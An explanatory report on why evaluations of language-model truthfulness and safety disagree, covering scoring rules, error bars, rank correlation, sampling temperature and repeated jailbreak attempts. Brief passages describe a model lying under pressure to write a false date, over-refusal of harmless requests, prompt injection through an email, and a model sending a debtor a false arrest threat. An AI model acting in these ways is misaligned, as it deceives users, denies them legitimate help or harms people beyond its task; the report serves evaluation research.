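# Why different evaluations disagree on which model is more truthful or safe

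## What an evaluation consists of and what a ranking says

An evaluation of a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) is a test with four parts: a set of prompts, the settings under which the model answers them, a way of judging the answers, and a rule that turns the judgments into a score. Developers publish evaluations of their own models, and universities, testing companies and government institutes publish evaluations too. Many of these tests are labeled "truthfulness" or "safety", and many produce a ranked table of models. The tables often conflict. Model A may rank above model B in one and below it in another, so someone buying or regulating a model gets different answers about which is more truthful or safe.

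The two tables can disagree even if neither contains a mistake. Evaluators make several decisions in going from a prompt to a rank, and two careful evaluators can make each of them differently.

### From a prompt to a rank

An item is a single entry in an evaluation. One item might be the question "When did the FDA, the US drug regulator, approve the first Ebola vaccine?" Another might be a harmful request, such as "Write a text message that will trick my grandmother into sending me her bank password." A different evaluator could ask about a more obscure drug, or replace the scam with a request for help with a weapon. The choice matters because an item that every model handles well does not distinguish between them, however important its subject.

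The evaluator then puts the item in a template, may add worked examples before it, and sets the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. The dataset's name doesn't specify these settings. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists what a full description of a test with answer options would include, such as the template, the format of the options, the scoring method, and the number, wording and order of the examples. For the harmful request, the evaluator also decides whether to leave the developer's safeguards on, which determines whether the test describes the product customers use or the underlying model.

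Suppose the model answers the question with "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in December 2019. Pfizer makes it, and it takes one dose." The date and the dose are right, but the maker is Merck. Suppose it answers the request with "I can't help you deceive your grandmother. Messages like that usually claim to come from the bank and warn that the account will close today." One evaluator collects only these two answers. Another collects ten answers to each prompt, or continues the conversation and presses the model.

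A judge then labels the answers. The judge may be a person, a simple program or another language model, and it usually works from a rubric, the written instructions on what counts as an error or a harm. Different judges can label the same answer differently. A program that searches for "2019" marks the vaccine answer correct, but a judge whose rubric forbids any false statement marks it wrong. A program that searches for "I can't help" records a refusal of the scam request, but a judge who reads the whole answer finds a short description of how the scam works and may label it harmful.

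A scoring rule converts labels into numbers. The vaccine answer contains three claims, two of them true, so it scores 0.67 if the evaluator uses the fraction of claims that are true and 0 if the whole answer must be free of error. The rule must also specify how to score "I don't know" and whether one harmful answer in ten attempts counts as a tenth of a failure or as a full failure.

The usual next step is to average. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvalBuilder*, write the model's score as the sum of its item scores divided by the number of items:

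score of model m = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N) / N

where each v lies between 0 and 1. The formula looks neutral, but it gives every item the same weight, and so gives most weight to whatever subject has the most items. Imagine a test with 900 questions on geography and 100 on medicine. One model gets 90% of the geography right and 50% of the medicine; a rival gets 80% of each. The plain average puts the first model ahead, 86 to 80. If the evaluator averages the two subjects instead, the rival leads by 80 to 70. No answer and no label has changed. An average may also be the wrong summary altogether: the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, suggests mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk.

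The ranking comes from sorting the models by their average scores. The evaluator still decides which models to include and whether a half-point difference counts as a tie.

The same guide separates generating answers from judging them. It advises judging every model in a comparison the same way. Generation is less clear-cut, because an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do may need to prompt each model in the way that suits it. This is sensible advice for a single evaluator, but two evaluators working independently can still differ in both how they prompt and how they judge.

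### Factuality, faithfulness and honesty

Before any of these steps, an evaluator chooses a construct, the property that the test is meant to measure. "Truthfulness" covers at least three constructs.

A statement is factual if it agrees with the world, and faithful if the document the model was given supports it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates unfaithfulness with a summary that says the FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine, when the source article says the vaccine was approved. That summary is also false, but a statement can be unfaithful and still be factual. In an example from *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model summarises a passage that says water has a smell, and writes "water is odorless". If it had written "water has a smell", the summary would have been faithful but false. Bao and colleagues note that researchers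 use the word "hallucination" for both kinds of failure, so a hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows which kind the evaluator counted, and out of how many answers.

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, distinguish a truthful AI, which says S only if S is true, from an honest AI, which says S only if it believes S. Whether language models believe anything is disputed, so a test needs an observable stand-in for belief. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, take a model's belief to be the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing pushes it to lie, provided that its answers to related questions are consistent with that answer. They measure honesty by comparing the belief with what the model says under pressure, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth.

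Suppose a model answers "2019" whenever it is asked directly when the FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine. A user then requests a press release for a firm that would like an earlier date, and the model writes, "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2017." This statement is dishonest because the model believes the correct date. A second model believes the date is 2017 and gives that answer however the question is asked, with or without pressure. The same sentence from this model is false but honest. The first model would therefore rank higher than the second on a factual quiz but lower on a test of honesty.

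Evans and colleagues themselves noted that if false statements bring rewards, a system required to be honest has a reason to acquire the false beliefs, which they call strategic delusion. Its statements would then match its beliefs, so it would count as honest under this definition. They took this as one reason to aim for truthfulness instead. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) attributes the problem to the definition, arguing that an agent that deludes itself in order to say something convenient performs an honest speech act only as part of a larger dishonest one. A test that compares statements with beliefs cannot detect a convenient false belief, but a factual quiz can if the evaluator knows the right answer.

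Papers use terms such as "honesty" and "faithfulness" in different senses. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) uses "epistemic honesty" to mean that a model admits the limits of its knowledge, so a model can be usually right and still epistemically dishonest. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that some researchers use "faithfulness" to mean that the reasoning a model writes down reflects how it reached its answer. In the classification that Alansari and Luqman adopt in *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), faithfulness errors include ignoring an instruction and contradicting oneself. Their example of a logical inconsistency is a model that works out 5 + 5 × 5 as 50, which most people would call a wrong answer. The title of a test is therefore poor evidence of what it measures, and its rubric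 and a few of its items are much better evidence.

### What "safe" can mean

Safety is looser still. Five different behaviours go by the name, and the message to the grandmother can illustrate all of them.

The simplest safe behavior is refusing a harmful request, such as a request to write a scam message. Resisting manipulation is harder. The user might claim to be writing a crime novel, split the request into innocent-looking pieces, or keep pressing for twenty turns. A model can refuse the direct request every time and still comply when the user claims to be writing a novel. People call a successful attempt a jailbreak. Evaluators usually report an attack success rate, which may be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of harmful goals that are achieved.

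Over-refusal is the opposite fault, in which a model declines harmless requests. For example, a bank employee asks what scam messages look like in order to warn elderly customers, and the model declines because the question resembles a harmful one. A program that answered "I can't help with that" to every prompt would get a perfect score on harmful requests and the worst possible score on over-refusal. A cautious model will therefore do better on a safety test that contains only harmful requests than on one that also includes harmless ones, even if both tests are accurate.

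In the remaining two cases, the user asks for nothing harmful. In the first, the grandmother has a model sort her email, and one email tells the model to forward her account details to a stranger. Models that follow instructions planted in a document like this are vulnerable to what is called prompt injection. Refusing users' harmful requests gives little protection here, because she made none. In the second, the model does harm that no one asked for. For example, a model told to collect an overdue payment may send the debtor a false threat of arrest because that seems likely to work. A list of questions and answers will miss this behavior, because it only shows up when the model can act or at least choose between actions.

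A single safety score may reflect any one of these behaviours or a blend of several. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) object to the habit of treating resistance to specific prompts as safety in general. They propose that evaluators report it as an observed frequency on those prompts. This would remove many apparent conflicts between evaluations, because two frequencies on two sets of prompts do not contradict each other.

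### Different scores and different orders

Even when two tests are meant to measure the same property, "they disagree" can mean two things. The example below uses five invented models and three invented tests. Scores are percentages, higher is better, and ranks are in brackets.

| Model | Test X | Test Y | Test Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 (1) | 51 (1) | 79 (3) |
| B | 80 (2) | 44 (2) | 81 (1) |
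| C | 79 (3) | 40 (3) | 76 (4) |
| D | 77 (4) | 31 (4) | 80 (2) |
| E | 74 (5) | 22 (5) | 75 (5) |

Tests X and Y rank the models in the same order, even though their scores differ by 41 points on average. Model E, for example, gets about three quarters of test X right and less than a quarter of test Y. Test Y may just be harder. Scores on tests X and Z differ by only 2.2 points on average, but a different model comes first on each.

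Rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It runs from 1, for identical orders, to −1, for exactly opposite ones, and is calculated from the ranks alone, not the underlying scores. There are two common versions.

Spearman's coefficient, written ρ, starts from the distance between a model's two ranks. Between X and Z the distances are 2 for A, 1 for B, 1 for C, 2 for D and 0 for E. Their squares are 4, 1, 1, 4 and 0, which add up to 10. With n models and no ties, the formula is

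ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n × (n² − 1))

and here ρ = 1 − 60/120 = 0.5.

Kendall's coefficient, τ, counts pairs of models instead. Five models make ten pairs. Tests X and Z order seven of them the same way and reverse three: A and B, A and D, C and D. Subtract the reversed pairs from the matching ones and divide by the total:

τ = (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4

*Signal and Noise* (2025) states that, without ties, τ is twice the share of model pairs that both tests put in the same order, minus one. A τ of 0.4 therefore means that the tests agree on 70% of pairs. For X and Y, both coefficients equal 1.

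The two versions differ when one model moves a long way. Suppose a further test kept the order of X except that A fell from first place to fourth. That also reverses three pairs (A with B, C and D), so τ is still 0.4. But the squared distances are now 9, 1, 1, 1 and 0, which add up to 12, and Spearman's ρ drops to 0.4 because squaring gives A's long fall more weight.

Two tests can have a high rank correlation and still disagree on the comparison that matters. If they rank five models identically except for which of A and B comes first, τ is 0.8 and ρ is 0.9. Most people would read these figures as strong agreement, but the tests conflict on exactly what a buyer choosing between A and B needs to know. It helps to check how each test ranks that pair before looking at the coefficient. It also helps to check the direction of each scale. A lower hallucination rate is better, while a higher accuracy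 score is better, so two tests that rank the models identically will show a correlation of −1 unless one of the scales is reversed.

Two evaluations disagree about which model is better only if they rank the models in a different order. Zhu and colleagues note that, in general, a benchmark can shift or compress every model's score without changing the order. The shift does matter to someone who needs an absolute level, such as a hospital that will accept no more than two wrong answers in a hundred. The hospital has to ask which test resembles its own questions, but the difference in scores gives it no reason to doubt the ranking.

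Where the order does differ, the possible causes are best checked in a sequence that runs, roughly, from what a person can settle at a desk to what takes new answers or new labels:

1. Chance and sampling settings come first. B and D are one point apart on test Z, and if a second run could swap them, there may be nothing to explain.
2. Then the property tested. If one test measures factuality and the other honesty, both rankings can be right.
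3. Then the scoring rule, above all its treatment of "I don't know". Where evaluators publish the counts of right, wrong and unanswered items, anyone can recompute both rankings under one rule.
4. Then the unit of analysis, the claim, sentence or whole answer in which the evaluator counted errors. This takes the answers themselves, as well as the totals.
5. Then the form of the task, such as answer options against free text. To test this cause, someone has to run the models again.
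6. Last, the judge. People have to read a sample of the answers and label them afresh, and they will not always agree with one another.

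## Whether the gap is larger than chance, and how sampling settings change it

Two tests can rank the same models differently because the gaps between the models are too small to distinguish from chance. An evaluator who had picked other questions, or run the same questions a day later, might have got the opposite result.

### The error on a score and on a difference

Imagine that an evaluator draws the items of a test at random from a huge pool of similar questions. A different draw would give a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses this picture to apply ordinary survey statistics to language models. If a model gets a share p of n items right, the standard error of that share is

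SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error is roughly how far the score typically falls from the score on the whole pool. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. The formula also works for an attack success rate or a hallucination rate, as long as each item is scored 0 or 1.

Suppose model A answers 40 of 50 questions correctly (80%) and model B answers 37 (74%). Their standard errors are 5.7 and 6.2 points. If we treat the two scores as separate measurements, the standard error of the difference is √(5.7² + 6.2²), or 8.4 points. A's lead is therefore 6 points, with a 95% margin of error of 16.5 points.

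That calculation leaves out a useful fact, which is that both models answered the same questions. An unusually easy set of questions would have helped both. A paired comparison therefore looks at each item and asks whether only one of the models got it right. If A alone is right on a share b of the items, and B alone on a share c, then

difference = b − c

SE of the difference = √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

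Suppose A alone is right on 5 of the 50 items and B alone on 2. The standard error falls to 5.2 points and the margin to 10.2. A's true lead could be from −4 to +16 points, so the test does not show which model is better. The table compares this with a 1,000-item test on which the models agree and disagree in the same proportions.

| Items | A's lead | Margin if scores are separate | Margin if scores are paired |
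|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 points | ±16.5 | ±10.2 |
| 1,000 | 6 points | ±3.7 | ±2.3 |

With 1,000 items, the lead is clear on either calculation, but a lead of 2 points would still be in doubt. Miller calculates that, on reasonable assumptions, a test needs about 1,000 independent questions to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time.

The margins for 50 items are a little too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the standard formulas usually give error bars that are too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. With so few items, it is easier to count the questions that separated A from B. There were only seven, and they split 5 to 2. Seven tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven 45% of the time. In the larger test the split is 100 to 40, and 140 tosses would give one at least that uneven less than once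 in a million tries.

Many safety tests are closer in size to the small example than to the large one. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the common test sets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that some studies use only 40 or 50 of them. If 75 of 150 prompts succeed, the 95% interval for the attack success rate runs from 42% to 58%.

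Evaluators often publish totals without item-by-item results, which makes a paired comparison impossible. The standard error of one model's score can then serve as an estimate of the paired standard error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that the two are usually about the same, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. In the 50-item example, the estimate is 5.7 points, compared with 5.2 calculated from the items. Wang's data all come from tests of correctness, so the estimate is only a rough guide for a safety test.

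### Related items and uncertain ranks

These formulas all assume that the items are independent, which is often untrue. A reading test may ask a dozen questions about one passage, and a safety test may include ten versions of one scam request. A model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of its questions wrong. In the extreme case, where all ten versions of each request succeed or fail together, 1,000 items carry no more information than 100, and the true standard error is about three times what the simple formula gives.

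Clustered standard errors correct for the tendency of scores within a group to move together. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, Miller found that this correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. A 2-point gap that looked statistically significant may no longer look so after the correction.

A ranked table involves many comparisons at once. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) calculate an interval for each model's rank. They test every pair of models for a reliable difference, correcting for the number of tests. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models reliably ahead of it. Its worst rank is the total number of models minus the number reliably behind it.

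Consider the invented tests X and Z from the previous section, which disagreed about three pairs of models. Suppose that on both tests only gaps of more than 3 points are reliable. On test Z, model B came first with 81, but it is reliably ahead of only C and E, so its rank could be anything from first to third. Model A came third and could be anywhere from first to fourth. The three disagreements now look like this:

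| Pair | Test X | Test Z |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A ahead by 2 | B ahead by 2 |
| A and D | A ahead by 5 | D ahead by 1 |
| C and D | C ahead by 2 | D ahead by 4 |

None of the three pairs has a reliable gap on both tests, so the evidence doesn't establish that any of the three apparent contradictions between the tables is real, or that the tests agree. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the term "statistically unresolved" for a pair whose interval includes zero.

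The right width for the intervals depends on what the reader wants to conclude. Neuhof and Benjamini analyzed results for 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, with 100 wordings of the prompt. When they counted every combination of question and wording as a separate observation, the models were clearly separated. When they counted each subject as one observation, the intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. The first analysis applies to these questions, while the second applies to new subjects, which is usually what a buyer cares about. Neuhof and Benjamini also suggest fixing in advance a margin below which a difference has no practical importance, such as 2 points, because a large enough test will find reliable differences too small to matter.

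### Too few models

A rank correlation between two tests also has a sampling error, which depends on the number of models. If two rankings of n models are unrelated, Spearman's ρ varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.5 for five models, 0.41 for seven and 0.24 for 18. The correlation of 0.5 between tests X and Z came from five models, so it would not be unusual even if the tests were unrelated.

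Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, an audit of four safety tests for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and judges whether each record is safe. AgentHarm gives a model harmful tasks and scores how much of each it completes. Across seven models, the share of harmless records that a model recognized as harmless correlated at −0.64 with its safety on AgentHarm. This looked like a trade-off, in which models that were better at recognizing harmless behavior were also more willing to do harm.

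With 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of 0.5 or more in either direction. The same R-Judge measure's correlation with MMLU scores also weakened, from 0.85 among the first nine models to 0.16 among 20. Someone who had stopped at nine might have concluded that R-Judge largely tests general knowledge.

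The figure of +0.02 is also uncertain, since leaving out a single developer's models can move it to anywhere between −0.22 and +0.39. The tests do rank the models differently, though. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models but recognized only 4% of the harmless records, the worst result. The researchers also redrew each test's items many times and got almost the same ranking each time, so an unlucky choice of questions probably doesn't explain the disagreement. But they ran each model only once on each test, so it's unknown how much the scores would change in a second run.

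### Running the same test again

A model that chooses its words partly at random can answer the same question correctly in the morning and wrongly in the afternoon. Wang calls this prediction noise, and calls the variation that comes from the choice of questions data noise. The two add up:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Averaging the scores of K answers to each question divides the prediction variance by K and leaves the data variance unchanged. This can help a lot because prediction variance is usually the larger of the two in paired comparisons of language models. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable if their scores are treated separately. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

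Some evaluators run a test several times and report the spread of the total scores as the margin of error. This spread measures only prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers when it is asked the same questions again. If two models each gave the same answers on every run, their scores would show no spread, but a score of 52 against 50 on a hundred true-or-false questions would still be weak evidence that one knew more.

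*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, at four temperatures. A language model labeled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. Across all temperatures, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label, depending on the model. The range was 5% to 12% at temperature 0 alone and 13% to 24% at temperature 1 alone. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models, the label of a single answer matched the majority label of five answers on 98.7% of requests at temperature 0 and on 90.3% at temperature 1.

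Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, found more stable safety verdicts. They sent each of 370 harmful requests five times to both GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 at temperature 0. The wording of DeepSeek's answers differed in 98% of the repeats, but no safety verdict changed for either model.

The two studies' results are closer than they seem. Larsen used three labels, so even a small move from refusal to partial help counted as a change, while Zhou and colleagues used only safe and unsafe. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of requests with changing labels fell from 25% to 11%. Some of the changes also came from the judge, which gave different labels to identical answers. The studies also tested different models, and neither study shows how much each factor contributed. Zhou and colleagues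 found that rewording a request mattered more than repeating it. Between 5% and 13% of requests that a model handled safely in their original form produced an unsafe answer in at least one of four rewordings.

Larsen's unstable requests were also concentrated in certain subjects. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the requests involving copyright had less than 80% agreement across the 20 runs, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm did. A safety test with many borderline requests will therefore be noisier than one of the same size made up of clearly harmful ones.

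Changes in individual verdicts need not change the total much, because they can cancel out. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) reports five runs of a knowledge test about Scrum, a method of managing software projects. Scores moved by 0.2 to 1.6 points between runs, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. Results for individual errors can be much less consistent. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports three runs of an automatic check for hallucinations. Of the real hallucinations that the check caught at least once, it caught only about 12% in all three runs and more than half in just one.

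If two tests disagree by 10 points on a knowledge quiz with hundreds of questions, rerunning the quiz is unlikely to remove the conflict. But a second run is the obvious thing to try when they disagree about whether a model is safe on one particular request.

### Temperature, reasoning effort and length limits

At temperature 0, a model picks the most probable next word at every step (greedy decoding). Evaluators like this setting because it reduces noise, but Miller advises against lowering the temperature for that purpose because it also changes what the test measures.

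Changing the sampling temperature can change a model's score without changing what the model knows. If a model gets a true-or-false question right 60% of the time at temperature 1, it gets that question right every time at temperature 0, and if it was right only 40% of the time, it gets it wrong every time. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer at temperature 1 is spread evenly between one third and 1 across the questions, so the model scores 67% on average. At temperature 0 the same model scores 75%.

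Jailbreak research usually uses greedy decoding (temperature 0), as Beyer and colleagues note, but chat products normally sample their answers. A test at temperature 0 may therefore miss harmful answers that users would occasionally receive. Temperature 0 also doesn't guarantee identical answers. In Larsen's tests, Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same text in all five runs for 73% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 18%. Small rounding differences in the hardware probably cause the variation. Evaluators can't always set the temperature, either. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.8 rejects the temperature setting when accessed through Amazon's Bedrock service.

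Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, and the evaluator can often set how much. More reasoning tends to help most on questions that take several steps. A table that compares one model at high effort with another at its default setting compares settings as well as models. An evaluator can make the comparison fair by giving both models equal computing budgets, to see which does more with them, or by running both at their default settings, to see what a customer would get without changing anything. These methods can produce different rankings, so the evaluator should say which one the table uses.

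Length limits can also change the result, because an answer that begins with a warning may go on to give harmful instructions, and a judge who sees only the opening will label it safe. Zhou and colleagues cut answers off at 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and Larsen at 512. Beyer and colleagues found no common standard in the field and recommend judging the whole answer. If the limit also covers the model's reasoning, the model may reach it before it answers.

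The evaluator then has to decide how to score unusable answers, whatever the cause. In the audit of agent-safety tests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a usable answer on only 116 of the 300 items of InjecAgent, a test of prompt injection. Its measured rate of resisting attacks is 32% if the evaluator drops the unusable answers, 74% if they count as safe, and 12% if they count as successful attacks. Gemini-2.5-Flash, which gave 297 usable answers, stays at 70% or 71% under all three rules. Llama therefore scores slightly higher than Gemini when unusable answers count as safe, and far lower under the other two rules.

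Even settings that few papers mention can have an effect this large. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one model with several reasonable choices of chat template, filter in the attack software, and numerical precision. The attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. It fell to 47% without a system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation).

### One attempt or a hundred

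Collecting several answers to each question reduces noise if the evaluator averages their scores. Combining them in another way measures something different and can reverse the ranking. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of getting each question right every time it answers, while a rival always gets the same 65% of questions right and the rest wrong. The rival has the higher average, 65% to 60%. If the evaluator instead collects five answers to each question and gives credit when at least three are correct, the first model scores about 68% and the rival still scores 65%. If one correct answer in five is enough, the first model scores about 99%.

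The same choice matters much more in safety testing, because people who want harmful help can keep trying. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. They point out that a rate estimates an underlying probability. To define that probability, researchers have to specify what counts as success, which harmful goals are included, and the conditions the attacker works under, including how many attempts are allowed.

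They give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate is a good measure of its probability. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail the first condition, however many patients it enrolled. An evaluation whose judge makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's would fail the second. A confidence interval doesn't address either problem, because it only accounts for random variation from sampling.

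One of their examples is a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. For the first method, the researchers generated 392 answers per goal and picked the most promising. For the second they generated one. If a goal has a probability p of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

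If a goal has a p = 0.01 chance of succeeding on each attempt, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in K = 392 independent attempts. The reported gap is therefore very weak evidence of which method is better.

The number of attempts can also reverse the safety ranking of two models. Suppose model A complies with probability 0.02 on each attempt at any harmful goal, while model B always complies on 10% of the goals and never on the rest. The table shows the share of goals achieved at least once.

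| Attempts per goal | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 10% |
| 6 | 11.4% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |

At one attempt, A looks five times as safe as B. From six attempts on, B looks safer, and at 100 it looks much safer. Both rankings are correct. The one-attempt rate describes a person who asks once and gives up, so it suits questions about how much harmful help a service gives casual users. The 100-attempt rate describes a determined person with time or a script, using a service that doesn't block repeated tries. If the provider suspends an account after three suspicious requests, the relevant row is near the top of the table, at least for an attacker with a single account.

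The table counts goals, but if "attack success rate" means the share of attempts that succeed, A scores 2% and B scores 10%, however many attempts the evaluator makes. Two evaluators could make the same 100 attempts on these models, both use the term correctly, and name different models as safer.

A reader also cannot work out the many-attempt rate from the one-attempt rate. Model B scores 10% on one attempt and 10% on 100 attempts. A model with a 10% chance of complying on each attempt at every goal would also score 10% on one attempt, but nearly 100% on 100 attempts. The reader needs the number of successful attempts for each goal, which evaluators seldom publish.

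This also explains why raising the temperature can increase the success rate over many attempts while barely changing the rate for one attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues tested two Llama 2 models at many sampling settings. The one-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the rate for at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made some goals less likely to succeed but gave a small chance to others that had practically none. For example, if two goals have success probabilities of 0 and 0.4, the average is 0.2, the same as if the probabilities were 0.1 and 0.3. But 49 attempts at each goal will almost certainly achieve both goals in the second case and only one in the first.

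Beyer and colleagues warn that a judge's mistakes also add up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers as harmful, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to fail on 63% of goals after 100 attempts at each. They recommend checking by hand the answers that the judge labels harmful, especially when the number of attempts is large.

A comparison can still show which model is safer when the models faced different numbers of attempts, because more attempts can only raise the share of goals achieved. If attacks achieve 40% of goals against one model on the first attempt and 10% against another after 100 attempts, the second model is safer at both one attempt and 100, provided the goals are the same and the judge is equally accurate for both. This inference fails when the model with the higher rate also faced more attempts.

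## What different truthfulness tests measure

In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first on two tests of truthfulness and did badly on a third. It scored 13 points on AA-Omniscience, a test from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis on which only four of 40 models scored above zero (The Decoder, *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*). It also led Google's own FACTS suite with 68.8 out of 100, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 62.1 (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard*). But Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from documents, found hallucinations in 13.6% of Gemini 3 Pro's summaries, which kept the model out of the top 25 on Vectara's leaderboard.

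The evaluators gave Gemini 3 Pro different tasks. On AA-Omniscience it had to recall facts without a document, while Vectara supplied a document and told it to use nothing else. A model that knows a lot and readily uses what it knows should do well on AA-Omniscience, and for the same reason may do badly on Vectara's test. The FACTS score averages four tasks, and most of Gemini 3 Pro's lead comes from two of them. Chance doesn't explain the conflict, because Vectara used more than 7,700 articles, which puts the margin of error on 13.6% under one point, and the margins on most parts of FACTS are two to four points.

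These tables are a year old and developers have since released stronger models, so a buyer shouldn't use them to choose a model. They are still worth studying because three evaluators tested the same model at about the same time.

### Answering from memory

In a closed-book test, the model gets only the question. AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right one adds, and "I don't know" scores zero. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first because it got 53% right, against 39% for both GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.

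It also had a hallucination rate of 88% on the same test. This means that when it failed to answer a question correctly, it gave a false answer 88% of the time instead of admitting that it didn't know. It gave false answers to about 41% of all questions. Vectara's 13.6% is a share of summaries, so the two hallucination rates can't be compared.

FACTS Parametric, the closed-book part of Google's suite, has 2,104 short questions with answers in Wikipedia, such as what the boiling point of triphosgene is and who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Google's researchers started from questions that interest many users, picked the less common topics, and kept only questions that five open-weight models (models anyone can download) all got wrong. Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% correctly and the next best model 63.2%. Because the filter makes the test difficult, a low score doesn't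 show how often a model would get an ordinary question wrong.

A test that asks only about invented items will tend to make models look more truthful than one that also asks about obscure real ones. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models 350 short questions, some about papers and artworks that don't exist and others about real ones that few people have heard of. The models were more likely to decline the questions about invented items, and had more trouble with the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model has usually been trained on some trace of an obscure paper, so a guess might succeed, while an invented title matches nothing in its training data.

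TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A model may learn these from human writing. At first, larger models did worse on the test because they repeated misconceptions more often, but Ren and colleagues note that still larger models later reversed this trend.

Scale Labs, which helped build a test of honesty, argues that TruthfulQA measures factual knowledge and can't show whether a model will contradict what it believes when it has a reason to lie. Many people still read a high TruthfulQA score as a sign of honesty. Ren and colleagues found that Anthropic also confused accuracy with honesty in 2023, when it defined its honesty evaluations as tests of whether a model gives accurate information.

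### Summarizing a supplied document

Vectara gives each model an article and asks for a summary. Its own detection model, HHEM, then scores the summary between 0 and 1, and the whole summary counts as hallucinated if it scores below 0.5. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below this threshold. Vectara leaves out replies in which a model says it can't summarize the text and reports them separately. Its top 25 includes only models that summarized at least 95% of the articles, so that a model can't reach the top by refusing difficult ones.

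The prompt requires the model to use only information from the passage, without inferring anything or drawing on its own knowledge, and to keep the summary to a fifth of the original length.

Suppose an article says that the FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in December 2019 but doesn't name the maker, and a model's summary refers to "the vaccine, made by Merck". The detail is true and may be useful to a reader, but it is an error because the article doesn't support it and the prompt forbids adding outside facts. If a user asks the model about the first Ebola vaccine without supplying an article, the same detail improves the answer, and a judge whose rubric requires the maker's name would mark down an answer without it. So the knowledge that helps a model on a closed-book test also gives it more outside facts to add to a summary.

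Results from FACTS Multimodal, a set of about 1,500 questions about images, partly support this explanation. An answer counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts that human annotators listed and does not contradict those facts, common knowledge or the image. Gemini 3 Pro covered the essential facts in 68.4% of its answers and avoided contradictions in 57.3%. The figures for GPT-5 were 59.9% and 64.7%. Gemini 3 Pro thus left out essential facts less often than GPT-5 but contradicted the facts or the image more often, as one would expect from a model that includes a lot of information in its answers.

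This doesn't prove that true additions explain its result on Vectara's test. Vectara breaks down its results by the article's subject, difficulty and length, but not by whether the unsupported statements were true. An unknown share of the 13.6% may come from misreading the article.

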